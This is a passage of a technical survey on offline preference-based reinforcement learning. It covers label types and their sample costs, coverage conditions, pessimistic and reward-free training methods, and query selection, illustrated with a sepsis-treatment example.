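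| Trajectories needed | At least about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | About $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | At most about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, times a factor that can grow exponentially with $H$ |

### Replacing many numbers with one

The figure for outcome labels comes from Ren and Xie. They prove that their algorithm needs at most on the order of this many trajectories, and that no algorithm can succeed with fewer in the worst case. For per-step labels, they cite an earlier lower bound. Doubling the task length multiplies the outcome-label requirement by 16 and the per-step bound by 8.

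Their worst case is a simple chain. The agent passes through $H$ states in a fixed order, whatever it does, and chooses between two actions in each. The better action has an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the worse one $(1-\Delta)/2$. The behaviour policy picks both equally often. The outcome label is either 0 or $H$, and its average equals the trajectory's return. With $m$ wrong actions, the chance of the high label is

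$$P(Y=H) = \frac12 + \frac{\Delta}{2} - \frac{\Delta}{H}\,m.$$

Suppose there are 20 steps and $\Delta = 0.05$, so a policy that is wrong at every step loses 1 point of return. A single wrong action lowers the chance of the high label by only 0.0025. Detecting a difference of $\delta$ in a probability near one half takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ observations, which here means 160,000 trajectories. If each step had its own label of 0 or 1, the learner would have to detect a difference of 0.05, which takes about 400 trajectories.

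In the chain, the agent's movements are deterministic and the data contain both actions at every step, so the extra difficulty comes only from combining 20 rewards into one label. The gap is larger than the factor of $H$ in the table because the $H^3$ bound covers harder problems in which the agent must also learn where its actions lead.

Noise in the label also contributes. If the label gave the exact return, 21 suitably varied trajectories would be enough to find the better action at all 20 steps by solving a set of linear equations. A survival label is closer to a noisy return than to an exact one.

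These rates describe how the data requirement grows, but they are a poor guide to how large a real dataset needs to be. The constant in the lower bound is about one millionth, so for this 20-step example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the proven minimum is less than one trajectory.

### Comparisons with an obvious answer

The same algorithm can learn from comparisons if the Bradley–Terry loss replaces the squared error on totals. Ren and Xie show that the guarantee then has the same leading dependence on $H$ and on coverage, up to constants that describe how people choose. But those constants also depend on $H$ and can be very large.

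The cause is the shape of the logistic curve $\sigma$. A learner can estimate the difference between two returns only from how often people pick each trajectory, and where the curve is nearly flat, a change in the difference barely alters their choices. The table shows the reciprocal of the slope, $1/\sigma'$, and the number of independent answers about one pair needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

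| Difference in returns | Chance of preferring the first | $1/\sigma'$ | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

At a difference of 10, people choose the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the learner needs several of these mistakes to estimate that difference.

The appendix to Ren and Xie's paper defines its main comparison constant by the slope at the largest possible difference in returns, which is $H$. If $\beta$ is the consistency of people's choices, as before, the constant is

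$$\alpha = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\sigma'(\beta H),$$

and the guarantee multiplies the number of trajectories by about $1 + 1/\alpha$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is about 44,000 for 10 steps and 970 million for 20.

If people were less consistent, fewer comparisons would have near-certain answers, but each answer would be noisier. The factor is smallest when $\beta$ is about $2.4/H$, where it is about $4.6H^2$, or 1,800 for 20 steps. At that $\beta$, the guarantee grows with $H^6$. "Up to constants" is therefore accurate only if the length of the task and people's consistency stay fixed.

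These figures are probably far too pessimistic for most datasets. Ren and Xie do not prove a matching lower bound for comparisons, and their constant allows for a pair in which one trajectory earns the maximum at every step and the other earns nothing. Recorded trajectories often have much closer returns. In the 20-step chain above, no two returns differ by more than 1 point, so $1/\sigma'$ is at most 5.1 when $\beta = 1$.

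By a rough calculation for that chain with $\beta = 1$, about 3,200 comparisons would be enough to detect the better action at a step, against 160,000 outcome labels. A comparison has only two possible answers, but they are much less noisy than a label that jumps between 0 and 20. If people were 20 times less consistent, the same task would take about 1.3 million comparisons. How much the learner gains from a label depends on its noise as well as on whether it is a number or a choice.

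### When only complete success counts

So far the return has been a sum over steps, so a mistake at one step lowers it by the same amount whatever happens at the others. Some tasks are instead all-or-nothing. A robot that performs 29 steps correctly but drops the part at the last one has failed. Ren and Xie prove that outcome labels can be nearly useless in such tasks.

Their example works like a combination lock. Each of $H$ steps has one right action and one wrong one, and the label is 1 only if every action is right. The recorded actions are random. Almost every trajectory fails, and each failure rules out just one of $2^H$ possible combinations. For any algorithm with $n$ trajectories, there is a combination for which the expected shortfall in the chance of success is at least

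$$\frac14\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Bringing the shortfall below 1/8 therefore requires at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, or about 268 million when $H = 30$. If each step were labelled right or wrong, a single trajectory would be enough to find the whole combination, because a wrong action implies that the other one is right. Comparing trajectories only by whether they succeed completely would hardly help, since almost every pair would consist of two failures.

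Success would be more common in recordings of better behaviour. If the behaviour policy chose the right action 90 per cent of the time, about one trajectory in 24 would succeed at all 30 steps, and one success is enough to show the right combination of actions. Labelling each block of ten steps separately would also help, because random behaviour would complete any given block about once in 1,000 trajectories.

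Ren and Xie also find more manageable cases between simple sums and all-or-nothing outcomes. The main condition is that different step rewards lead to measurably different outcomes in the recorded data. The combination lock does not meet this condition because nearly every recorded outcome is zero, whatever the combination.

### Covering trajectories as well as steps

A dataset may contain every useful decision but lack the useful combinations of decisions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that these missing combinations can make it impossible to learn from comparisons of whole trajectories.

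In a two-step version of their construction, doctors can treat a patient or hold back, once in the morning and once in the evening. Half of the recorded patients received treatment only in the morning and half only in the evening. There are two possible reward functions. One gives 1 point each time a doctor treats and nothing for holding back, and the other does the reverse.

| Morning and evening | In the records | Return if treating is right | Return if holding back is right |
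|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, hold back | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back, treat | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Treat, treat | No | 2 | 0 |
| Hold back, hold back | No | 0 | 2 |

Both recorded trajectories earn 1 point under either reward function, so people would choose between them at random, and no number of comparisons could show which function is correct. Any policy the learner chooses will score at least 1 point below the best policy under one of the two functions. Outcome labels don't help either, because every recorded total is 1, but a single per-step label would identify the correct function.

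The data appear to cover individual steps well in this example. The *concentrability coefficient*, which theorems use to measure this coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the target policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that action in that state. Here it is 2, because the data include each action half the time at each step. The same ratio for complete trajectories is infinite, because the best trajectory never appears in the data.

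Zhan and colleagues propose a coefficient designed for comparisons. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e_r(\tau,\tau')$ be the error in its predicted difference between the returns of two trajectories. The coefficient is

$$C_{\text{pref}} = \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\mu}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded pairs}}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}},$$

with negative values counted as zero. Here $\pi$ is the target policy and $\mu$ is a reference, usually the source of the recorded trajectories. The coefficient is large if some candidate reward fits the recorded pairs well but misjudges how much better the target policy is than the reference. In the example, the wrong reward function has an error of 2 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator.

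The number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with $C_{\text{pref}}^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over the possible differences in return. Because $\kappa$ is squared, near-certain comparisons increase this number even more than in Ren and Xie's bound. If returns can differ by 10, $\kappa^2$ is about 485 million. Learning what the actions do is less demanding, because that part of the guarantee needs coverage only of single steps.

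$C_{\text{pref}}^2$ never exceeds the coverage ratio for complete trajectories, but that ratio can be very large. If the policy that collected the data chose randomly between two actions for 20 steps, the single-step ratio is 2 and the trajectory ratio is $2^{20}$, about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that some problems require trajectory coverage. In one, the reward depends on the complete sequence of actions, so seeing parts of the sequence in other trajectories doesn't help the learner.

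Ren and Xie's guarantee for comparisons needs coverage only of single steps. This is compatible with the result above because they assume that the behaviour policy depends only on the current state. If the morning and evening choices were independent in the hospital example, a quarter of patients would receive both treatments and another quarter neither, and comparing those patients would reveal the correct reward.

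In the recorded data, the evening decision depends on the morning one. Adding the morning's treatment to the state would satisfy Ren and Xie's assumption, but coverage of single steps would then fail too, because no patient in the records was treated in both the morning and the evening. A hospital dataset can therefore appear to have good coverage only because its description of the patient omits something the doctors took into account.

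When Ren and Xie's assumption holds and the return is a sum of step rewards, one of their lemmas implies a much smaller upper bound on Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. With 20 steps and random choices between two actions, the upper bound on $C_{\text{pref}}^2$ is 20 instead of a million.

Another solution is to ask people to compare single decisions. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, where people judge each action by the return it would bring if every later decision were the best one. The guarantee then depends on how much one decision can change the return, which is often far less than the difference between two complete trajectories. But the doctor has to foresee the consequences of each treatment, and the analysis assumes that other actions are rarely almost as good as the best one.

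### Speed and agreement among people

The theory counts labels but doesn't account for the effort each one takes. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback with human participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding and less frustrating. Each comparison involves two segments, though, so they judged about 17 segments a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

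Ratings can also provide more information about order than comparisons do. If a person rates 15 segments and puts three at each of five levels, the ratings order 90 of the 105 possible pairs. Ratings can show that both segments in a pair are bad, which a simple comparison cannot. White and colleagues found that ratings could produce better policies than comparisons, with both simulated and human feedback.

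It is difficult to choose how many levels a rating scale should have. In White and colleagues' simulated tests on a walking robot, ratings with five or six levels led to better policies than comparisons did. On a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three levels did better than comparisons, but adding more levels made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the results worsened because the boundaries between their simulated ratings were evenly spaced.

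Comparisons were faster than ratings in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a study of paintings. They took about 14 seconds for abstract art and 8 seconds for representational art, while ratings took 25 and 29 seconds. This result may differ from White and colleagues' because a person can take in two pictures at a glance but has to watch two clips. The study had very few raters, and comparisons did not consistently improve their agreement. One rater's agreement on the beauty of abstract works was 0.76 with comparisons and 0.41 with ratings, but for some others agreement was higher with ratings.

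Different people can mean different things by the same rating. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that this makes even a thumbs-up ambiguous. It adds that a comparison has a clear meaning, but its usefulness depends on which pair is compared. Suppose people prefer A to B and C to D. If they then prefer B to C, the three answers rank all four items. If the third question instead compares A with D, and people prefer A, the order of B and C remains unknown.

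A reward model can use ratings without treating them as exact quantities. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward model by drawing one trajectory from each rating level and ranking the trajectories by predicted return. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. If trajectories rated 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$. The method needs no numerical boundary between "neutral" and "good", and it allows trajectories with the same rating to have different returns.

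In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people rated robot behaviour and reported a low mental workload. Their method outperformed White and colleagues' method, although results varied widely between participants. This supports ratings as practical feedback but does not show that they are better than comparisons, because the tests against preference methods used simulated labels. The new method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that people never put a trajectory in the wrong class.

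Better tools can narrow the gap in speed. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let experts compare groups of behaviours instead of separate pairs, and the experts gave 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time. Policies trained from the group comparisons had an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for ordinary pairs, but the study was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

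People could also explain a comparison by marking which parts of each trajectory were good or bad. *Tell me why* (2024) reports that such marks speed up learning and could reduce the total human feedback needed, although each answer takes more mental effort. Its experiments had no human participants, so they cannot show whether the saving is worth the effort.

### When to ask for numbers

Numerical labels are the better choice when the number already exists and means the same thing in every record, as with survival. If 21 per cent of patients die, only a third of random pairs contain one survivor and one patient who died, and the other pairs are tied, so turning survival labels into comparisons adds nothing. Doctors' comparisons would be more useful for the 62 per cent of pairs in which both patients survived.

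Numerical labels are also better when the absolute level of the reward matters, for example when the agent can end a task early. The same applies when nearly all the recorded behaviour is poor, because a reward model trained on comparisons may learn which failure is least bad without learning that none of them is acceptable.

Per-step labels make sense when trajectories are scarce, when the task is all-or-nothing or when decisions usually occur in the same combinations. In the general bounds, they reduce the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $H$, but each trajectory then needs $H$ judgements, so the total number of judgements may be about the same. The labels are useful only if someone can judge a step fairly on its own. For example, a doctor may be able to say that a dose was dangerously high but not how much it contributed to a death three days later.

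Comparisons are better when people use a rating scale differently or when the scale is too coarse to show the differences between trajectories. Two hospital stays may both deserve a grade of 4 even when a doctor can easily tell which went better. If it is unclear which kind of label will work, ratings are more flexible because researchers can later convert each person's ratings into comparisons. Comparisons alone can't show how good a trajectory is on an absolute scale, but adding a few ratings of the same trajectories could.

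## Training a policy on a learned reward without new interaction

Kang and colleagues describe the usual way to train an offline policy from people's comparisons:

1. Fit the reward model to the compared segments with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Write the model's predictions onto every recorded step as rewards.
3. Run an ordinary offline algorithm on the result.

Most of the rewards in the relabelled dataset are guesses. If doctors compared 500 pairs of sepsis patients, they would judge at most 1,000 of the 19,275 stays, and the model would have to predict the rewards for the other 95 per cent or so from those comparisons.

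### Implicit Q-learning

Researchers often use implicit Q-learning for the last step. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it.

Ordinary Q-learning values a state by the highest estimate $Q(s,a)$ over all actions, including those that nobody tried there. Averaging over the recorded actions avoids the untried ones, but it only measures how well the behaviour policy does. Implicit Q-learning also uses only recorded actions, but leans towards the better ones. It fits a state value $V(s)$ by minimising

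$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\rho - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger $\rho$ puts more weight on actions that are better than $V(s)$, which raises $V(s)$ towards the value of the best recorded action. Suppose ten patients were in the same state, and doctors gave eight of them a low dose worth 0 and the other two a higher dose worth 1.

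| $\rho$ | $V(s)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

The algorithm then fits $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, and alternates between fitting $V$ and $Q$. The fit for $Q$ averages over the next states that followed an action. Without this separate average, a single patient who recovered by luck could make a poor treatment look good.

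Finally, the policy copies the recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{\eta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. It would give the higher dose 20 per cent of the time with $\eta = 0$, as the doctors did, and 83 per cent of the time with $\eta = 3$.

Choosing $\eta$ is harder when the reward is learned. Doubling every reward changes these weights exactly as doubling $\eta$ does, and raises the 83 per cent to 99. Comparisons determine the scale of the reward only through an assumption about how consistently people choose, so a value of $\eta$ that works with one reward model may be too high for another. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that implicit Q-learning's total return fell by 17.2 per cent without reward normalisation and by 16.2 per cent when $\rho$ was too high.

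### How reward errors and value errors combine

The reward model is least reliable where people made few comparisons, and the value estimate is least reliable where the records contain few examples of an action. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate both errors have inflated.

Suppose all 25 sepsis treatments are equally good in some state, and their value estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.0 points too high on average. Adding independent errors of the same size from the learned reward raises this to 2.8. If the two errors are always equal, which is the worst case for unusual treatments that are rare in both datasets, it rises to 3.9.

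Implicit Q-learning reduces the error in the value estimates because it never evaluates an unrecorded action. It has less protection against errors in the reward, because it favours the recorded actions with the highest estimates, including any whose reward the model overestimates. The target for $Q$ also includes the next state's value, so overestimating the reward at one step raises the estimates for the steps leading to it.

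The algorithm can also join the start of one recorded trajectory to the end of another. Kostrikov and colleagues count this as a strength because it can produce a good policy from mediocre trajectories. It is also a risk when the reward is learned, because people may never have compared anything like the joined trajectory, and learning from comparisons can require data that covers whole trajectories.

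For the combined problem, Pace and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that adds a transition term to a reward term. More recorded steps reduce the first and more comparisons reduce the second. If the best policy learnable from the records with the true reward falls short by $\epsilon_T$, and the target is a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$, the number of comparisons their method needs grows as

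$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2}.$$

Suppose the target is to lose at most 20 points to errors. If poor knowledge of the transitions accounts for 10 points, 10 remain for errors in the reward. If it accounts for 15, only 5 remain, and the learner needs four times as many comparisons. Uncertainty about what a drug does therefore increases the number of comparisons needed to learn which results doctors prefer.

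In interactive training, raters can mark down behaviour that exploits a mistake in the reward model, and running the policy in the environment reveals the results of its actions. Offline training has neither correction. People can still rate simulated trajectories, but if the simulator overstates a drug's effect, for example, doctors will be rating recoveries that would not happen.

Training a policy on a learned reward can lead to *overoptimisation*, where the learned reward rises so far that the true objective gets worse. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite an earlier finding that the true reward first rises and then falls as training continues. Offline, nobody can see the turning point, because the learned reward may keep rising after the true reward starts to fall.

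*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports overoptimisation on two tasks with a simulated walking robot. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range whatever the true rewards were, and policies based on them earned much lower returns than policies based on the true reward. This is clear evidence of a poor reward model but weaker evidence of overoptimisation, because the comparison does not track the true return as training goes on.

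### Penalising uncertainty

A pessimistic learner looks for the policy with the best worst case. It considers every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and every model of the transitions that fits the records nearly as well as the best one. It then scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them. Searching through all these combinations is impractical, so Pace and colleagues subtract penalties from the reward at each step instead:

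$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda_R u_R - \lambda_T u_T.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $u_R$ and $u_T$ measure uncertainty about the reward and the transitions, and $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_T$ set the size of the penalties. The method then trains the policy to maximise the total of the penalised reward $\tilde r$ in an estimated model of the transitions.

Like Provable Data Sharing, Pace and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much networks disagree. They train a group of networks, called an ensemble, each on a different random sample of the same data. $\hat r$ is the ensemble's average prediction, and $u_R$ is the largest difference between any two members' predictions. Three reward models might score two treatments as follows.

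| Treatment | Predictions | Average | Largest difference | Score with $\lambda_R = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B has the higher estimate, but A scores higher after the penalty. The transition penalty works similarly. If one model predicts a 70 per cent chance that a patient recovers and another predicts 60 per cent, their probabilities of recovery and of no recovery each differ by 0.1, for a total disagreement of 0.2. The method multiplies this total by the largest possible return to express it in units of reward.

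Reward models trained on comparisons must be set to a common level before their disagreement is meaningful. Two models could predict every choice identically even though their rewards differ by 5 points at every step. Zhu and colleagues rule out such constant offsets in their theory by requiring the reward's parameters to sum to zero.

### When the best-fitting reward gives a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism can be necessary even when the reward model is accurate on average. They study rewards that are linear in $d$ known features and fit them by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. With $n$ comparisons, the typical error on the compared pairs shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. On some problems, however, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the optimal policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, for every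 $n$ above 1. With a pessimistic estimate, the expected shortfall shrinks at about the same rate as the error.

Suppose doctors compare treatment A with treatment B thousands of times but compare treatment C with A only once. A is the best treatment and is worth 1 point more than C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the doctor will still choose C in that single comparison with a probability of 27 per cent. If the doctor chooses C, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward allowed, because no other comparison contradicts it, and the policy chooses C. The expected loss is 0.27 points, and further comparisons of A with B do not reduce it. A pessimistic learner would give C a low score, because one comparison is little evidence about it, and would choose A.

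The guarantee depends on the data covering the good treatment, because a pessimistic learner gives up possible improvements that can't be confirmed from the data. If C were 1 point better than A, the pessimistic learner would still choose A and lose the full point. The learner without pessimism would choose C 73 per cent of the time and lose only 0.27 points on average.

The weight on the penalty determines how much estimated reward the learner gives up for certainty. In the table above, B stays ahead of A if $\lambda_R$ is below about 0.57. A very large weight produces a policy that does whatever the data make most certain, even if it works badly. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the right widths for their theory's confidence sets, so in practice someone has to choose the weights.

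With a simulator, a researcher could try several penalty weights and keep the one whose policy performs best. Offline, the researcher can't choose the weight by comparing the policies' predicted returns. A penalty can only lower the highest predicted return that training can find, so this comparison would favour a weight of zero.

### Limiting the actions instead

Another form of pessimism keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The usual version subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the new policy and a policy trained to imitate the records. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) uses a hard limit instead. The new policy can choose only actions within a fixed distance of the imitating policy's action. If the imitating policy chooses a dose of 0.4 and the limit is 0.1, the new dose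 must lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

The limit also makes training easier because there are fewer actions to search. In tests on simulated robots, the method always found policies that performed better than the recorded behaviour. But the learner in these tests could practise with the environment's true transitions, and only the preferences came from a fixed dataset. The results therefore support the limit as a defence against reward errors, but give little evidence about errors in the reward and transition estimates together.

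A hard limit also does not depend on what people compared, so it allows a common treatment that no doctor judged and rules out a rare one that doctors consistently preferred.

### Learning the policy directly from preferences

Some methods avoid a separate reward model. Kang and colleagues give two reasons: a single number per step may lose information about what people liked, and a policy trained on a flawed reward may exploit its errors.

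OPPO trains a network to compress each recorded trajectory into a list of numbers, $z$, and a policy that receives $z$ learns to reproduce the trajectory. Meanwhile, the method searches for an ideal list, $z^*$, that is close to the lists for preferred trajectories and far from those for rejected ones. After training, the policy uses $z^*$ as an input when choosing actions.

Kang and colleagues compared OPPO with Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the actions that led to a given return. Each entry in the table is the sum of a simulated robot's scores on three datasets, so expert performance would be 300.

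| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 283.2 | 261.7 | 172.8 | 717.7 |
| Decision Transformer, learned reward | 241.4 | 271.2 | 170.4 | 683.0 |
| Decision Transformer, true reward | 275.4 | 269.7 | 169.4 | 714.5 |

OPPO's lead over the learned reward came entirely from Hopper, since the learned reward did slightly better on the other two robots combined. The labels were also simulated, and the Hopper results used 50,000 of them. With 500 labels, OPPO's Hopper total fell to 250.9.

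With human labels, OPPO outscored implicit Q-learning trained on a reward from Preference Transformer, with totals of 382.2 against 334.9 on four walking datasets and 355.3 against 298.7 on four robot-arm datasets. OPPO also beat implicit Q-learning trained on the true reward in both groups, so part of its advantage probably comes from how it trains the policy rather than from avoiding a reward model.

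*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) keeps the value estimate but drops the reward network. A value function already implies a reward, because the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

If $Q$ is 5, the next state is worth 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward is $5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$. The method puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts $Q$ until the rewards fit people's choices. In robot tests, it was competitive with methods that use two to ten times as many parameters. But the implied reward changes as $Q$ changes, which sometimes makes training less stable than with a fixed reward.

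*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) also drops the value function. It starts from the regret model of Knox and colleagues. As *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) explains, minus the regret is equal to the sum of the optimal advantages, which measure how each action compares with the best available. If the agent also earns a small bonus for acting randomly, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. The method can therefore replace the advantage with the policy itself. Leaving out the discount factor,

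$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t\in\tau_1}\log\pi(a_t|s_t) - \alpha\sum_{t\in\tau_2}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the policy gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the two actions in one segment, and 0.2 and 0.5 to those in another. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the predicted chance of preferring the first segment is two in three. Training adjusts the policy to fit people's choices, with no reinforcement learning at all. Direct preference optimisation makes a similar substitution for language models.

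This does not remove the danger that the policy will take unfamiliar actions. Suppose people prefer one of two actions in the same state, and the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 10 per cent and the rejected one 1 per cent. The formula then gives a 91 per cent probability that people choose the preferred action, but the policy takes some other action 89 per cent of the time, perhaps one that never appears in the data. The loss therefore needs an extra term to keep the policy close to the data.

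*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPPO, which trains a policy to raise a score for how well it agrees with people's preferences. With human labels, DPPO matched or outperformed existing methods. On tasks with many variables to control, it even outperformed offline algorithms that used the true reward.

These successes depend on the data. Yang and colleagues tested OPPO and DPPO on recordings of agents that had explored without a goal, which contain little good behaviour. With 2,000 simulated preferences, the best method with a reward model matched or exceeded both in average return on each of four simulated bodies. That best method was often one that could choose its own comparisons, an advantage OPPO and DPPO did not have.

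### Labels of plus one and minus one

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Reward Labeling*, assign rewards directly from preferences, without training a reward model. They give every step in a preferred trajectory a reward of +1 and every step in a rejected one −1, then run any offline algorithm. They prove that no other labels fit the preferences better if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and each trajectory appears in only one comparison. When the same step appears in several trajectories, they average its labels, so a step that comes from preferred trajectories 80 per cent of the time gets 0.6.

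Training a network on these labels is close to reward modelling. It raises the network's predictions for preferred steps and lowers them for rejected ones, as the Bradley–Terry loss does, but the Bradley–Terry loss makes smaller changes for pairs that the model already predicts well. If that loss were linear, the two methods would change the network in the same direction and proportions. A similar link holds for some methods that fit a value function directly to preferences.

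In many of the tests, the policies did about as well as policies trained on the true rewards. The labels are crude, however, because a good decision gets −1 if the patient's stay lost its comparison, even to an excellent stay. The offline algorithm has to distinguish good decisions from bad ones by averaging over many similar steps. The method also labels only the trajectories that people compared, so with few comparisons most of the records have no rewards.

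### Learning from unlabelled records first

Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, learns from the unlabelled records before using any preferences. For each action, it estimates how often the agent will later visit each kind of state, giving less weight to visits further in the future. Suppose giving more fluid leads to the equivalent of six future steps with stable blood pressure and two with low pressure, while giving less leads to three and five. If the reward is 1 for a stable step and −1 for a low one, more fluid has a value of 4 and less fluid a value of −2. If the reward changes, the algorithm only has to recalculate these sums.

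A full table of visits would be too large for most problems, so the method factors it into two networks. One describes each action's future and the other, $B(s,a)$, describes each step by a few hundred numbers. A vector $z$ of the same length specifies the task, and the method also trains a policy for each possible $z$. Preferences then only have to identify the right $z$. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the averages of $B$ over two segments, the method chooses $z$ to fit

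$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2) = \frac{e^{z^\top b_1}}{e^{z^\top b_1}+e^{z^\top b_2}}.$$

With $B$ fixed, this search has no false optima to get stuck in. A second stage adjusts the networks and $z$ together.

The table gives average returns with 2,000 simulated preferences. The middle column comes from a version that trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and used it with the same kind of pre-trained networks.

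| Simulated body | Best earlier preference method | Pre-training with a reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

On the first two bodies, most of the improvement came from pre-training, and less came from avoiding a separate reward model. In a related test on the quadruped, cutting the number of preferences from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 per cent. This is consistent with the method's design, since it learns what actions do from the records and needs the preferences only to select a task.

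The gains were smaller with human labels. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, FB-PbRL succeeded 71 per cent of the time and LiRE 70 per cent. On two tasks with a robot hand and a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70 to DPPO's 76 on the first and 89 to DPPO's 75 on the second.

Pre-training cannot make up for missing recordings either. In a task where a point must move to one of four corners, FB-PbRL averaged a return of 571 but scored only 6 for the bottom right corner. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the recordings covering the area unevenly, and also to the limited information in short segments.

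### What an explicit reward is useful for

An explicit reward lets researchers check what the policy is optimising, for example by comparing the learned returns of patients who died with those of patients who recovered. OPPO and contrastive preference learning train a policy without learning a reward, so researchers can see which treatments the policy recommends but not whether those recommendations are based on patients' survival or on an irrelevant pattern in the comparisons.

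A hospital could also keep a learned reward and switch to a better offline algorithm, add a penalty for a newly discovered side effect, or retrain the policy when a new drug becomes available. Xu, Suresh and colleagues describe a learned reward as a succinct and transferable definition of the task. The policy in contrastive preference learning, by contrast, represents advantages, which depend on what is possible later. If a new drug makes low blood pressure easier to treat, the advantages of earlier decisions change even though doctors value the same outcomes.

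Some methods without a reward model keep this benefit. In inverse preference learning, a researcher can calculate the implied reward for each step from $Q$ and the next state's value. In FB-PbRL, $z^\top B(s,a)$ serves as the implied reward. These rewards may still be hard to interpret, but researchers can compare their totals for recorded trajectories in the same way.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward learned from earlier tasks can help a robot learn a new one. The researchers collected 100 human preferences for each of several robot tasks and trained one reward model on all of them, together with a network that represents the difference between two trajectories in a form shared across tasks. The robot then learned a new task by practising, with no human labels for that task.

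During practice, the method matches pairs of new trajectories to similar pairs from the old tasks and reuses their labels. It gives a reused label less weight if the matching pairs' labels disagree or if the new pair is unfamiliar. For example, if 80 per cent of the matches favour one trajectory and the unfamiliarity score is average for the old tasks, the label has a weight of $0.8 \times e^{-1}$, or about 0.29.

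After training in simulation, a real robot arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved objects into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that also transfers preferences between tasks, succeeded in 2 of 10 stacking trials and 1 of 10 container trials. The transferred reward model mainly sped up early learning, since the robot learned more slowly at first without it but caught up on several tasks.

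Wang and colleagues assume that people care about the same things in the old and new tasks, such as smooth movement and a direct approach. Preferences about sepsis treatment might transfer to another form of shock but would not cover a concern that never arose in sepsis. PrefO2O also learns the new task by practising it, so a hospital could reuse a reward model but would still need an offline method to train the policy.

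## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The 19,275 stays in the sepsis records make about 186 million possible pairs, and doctors may have time to compare only a few hundred. Predictable answers add almost nothing to the reward model, so a learner with few questions should ask about pairs for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

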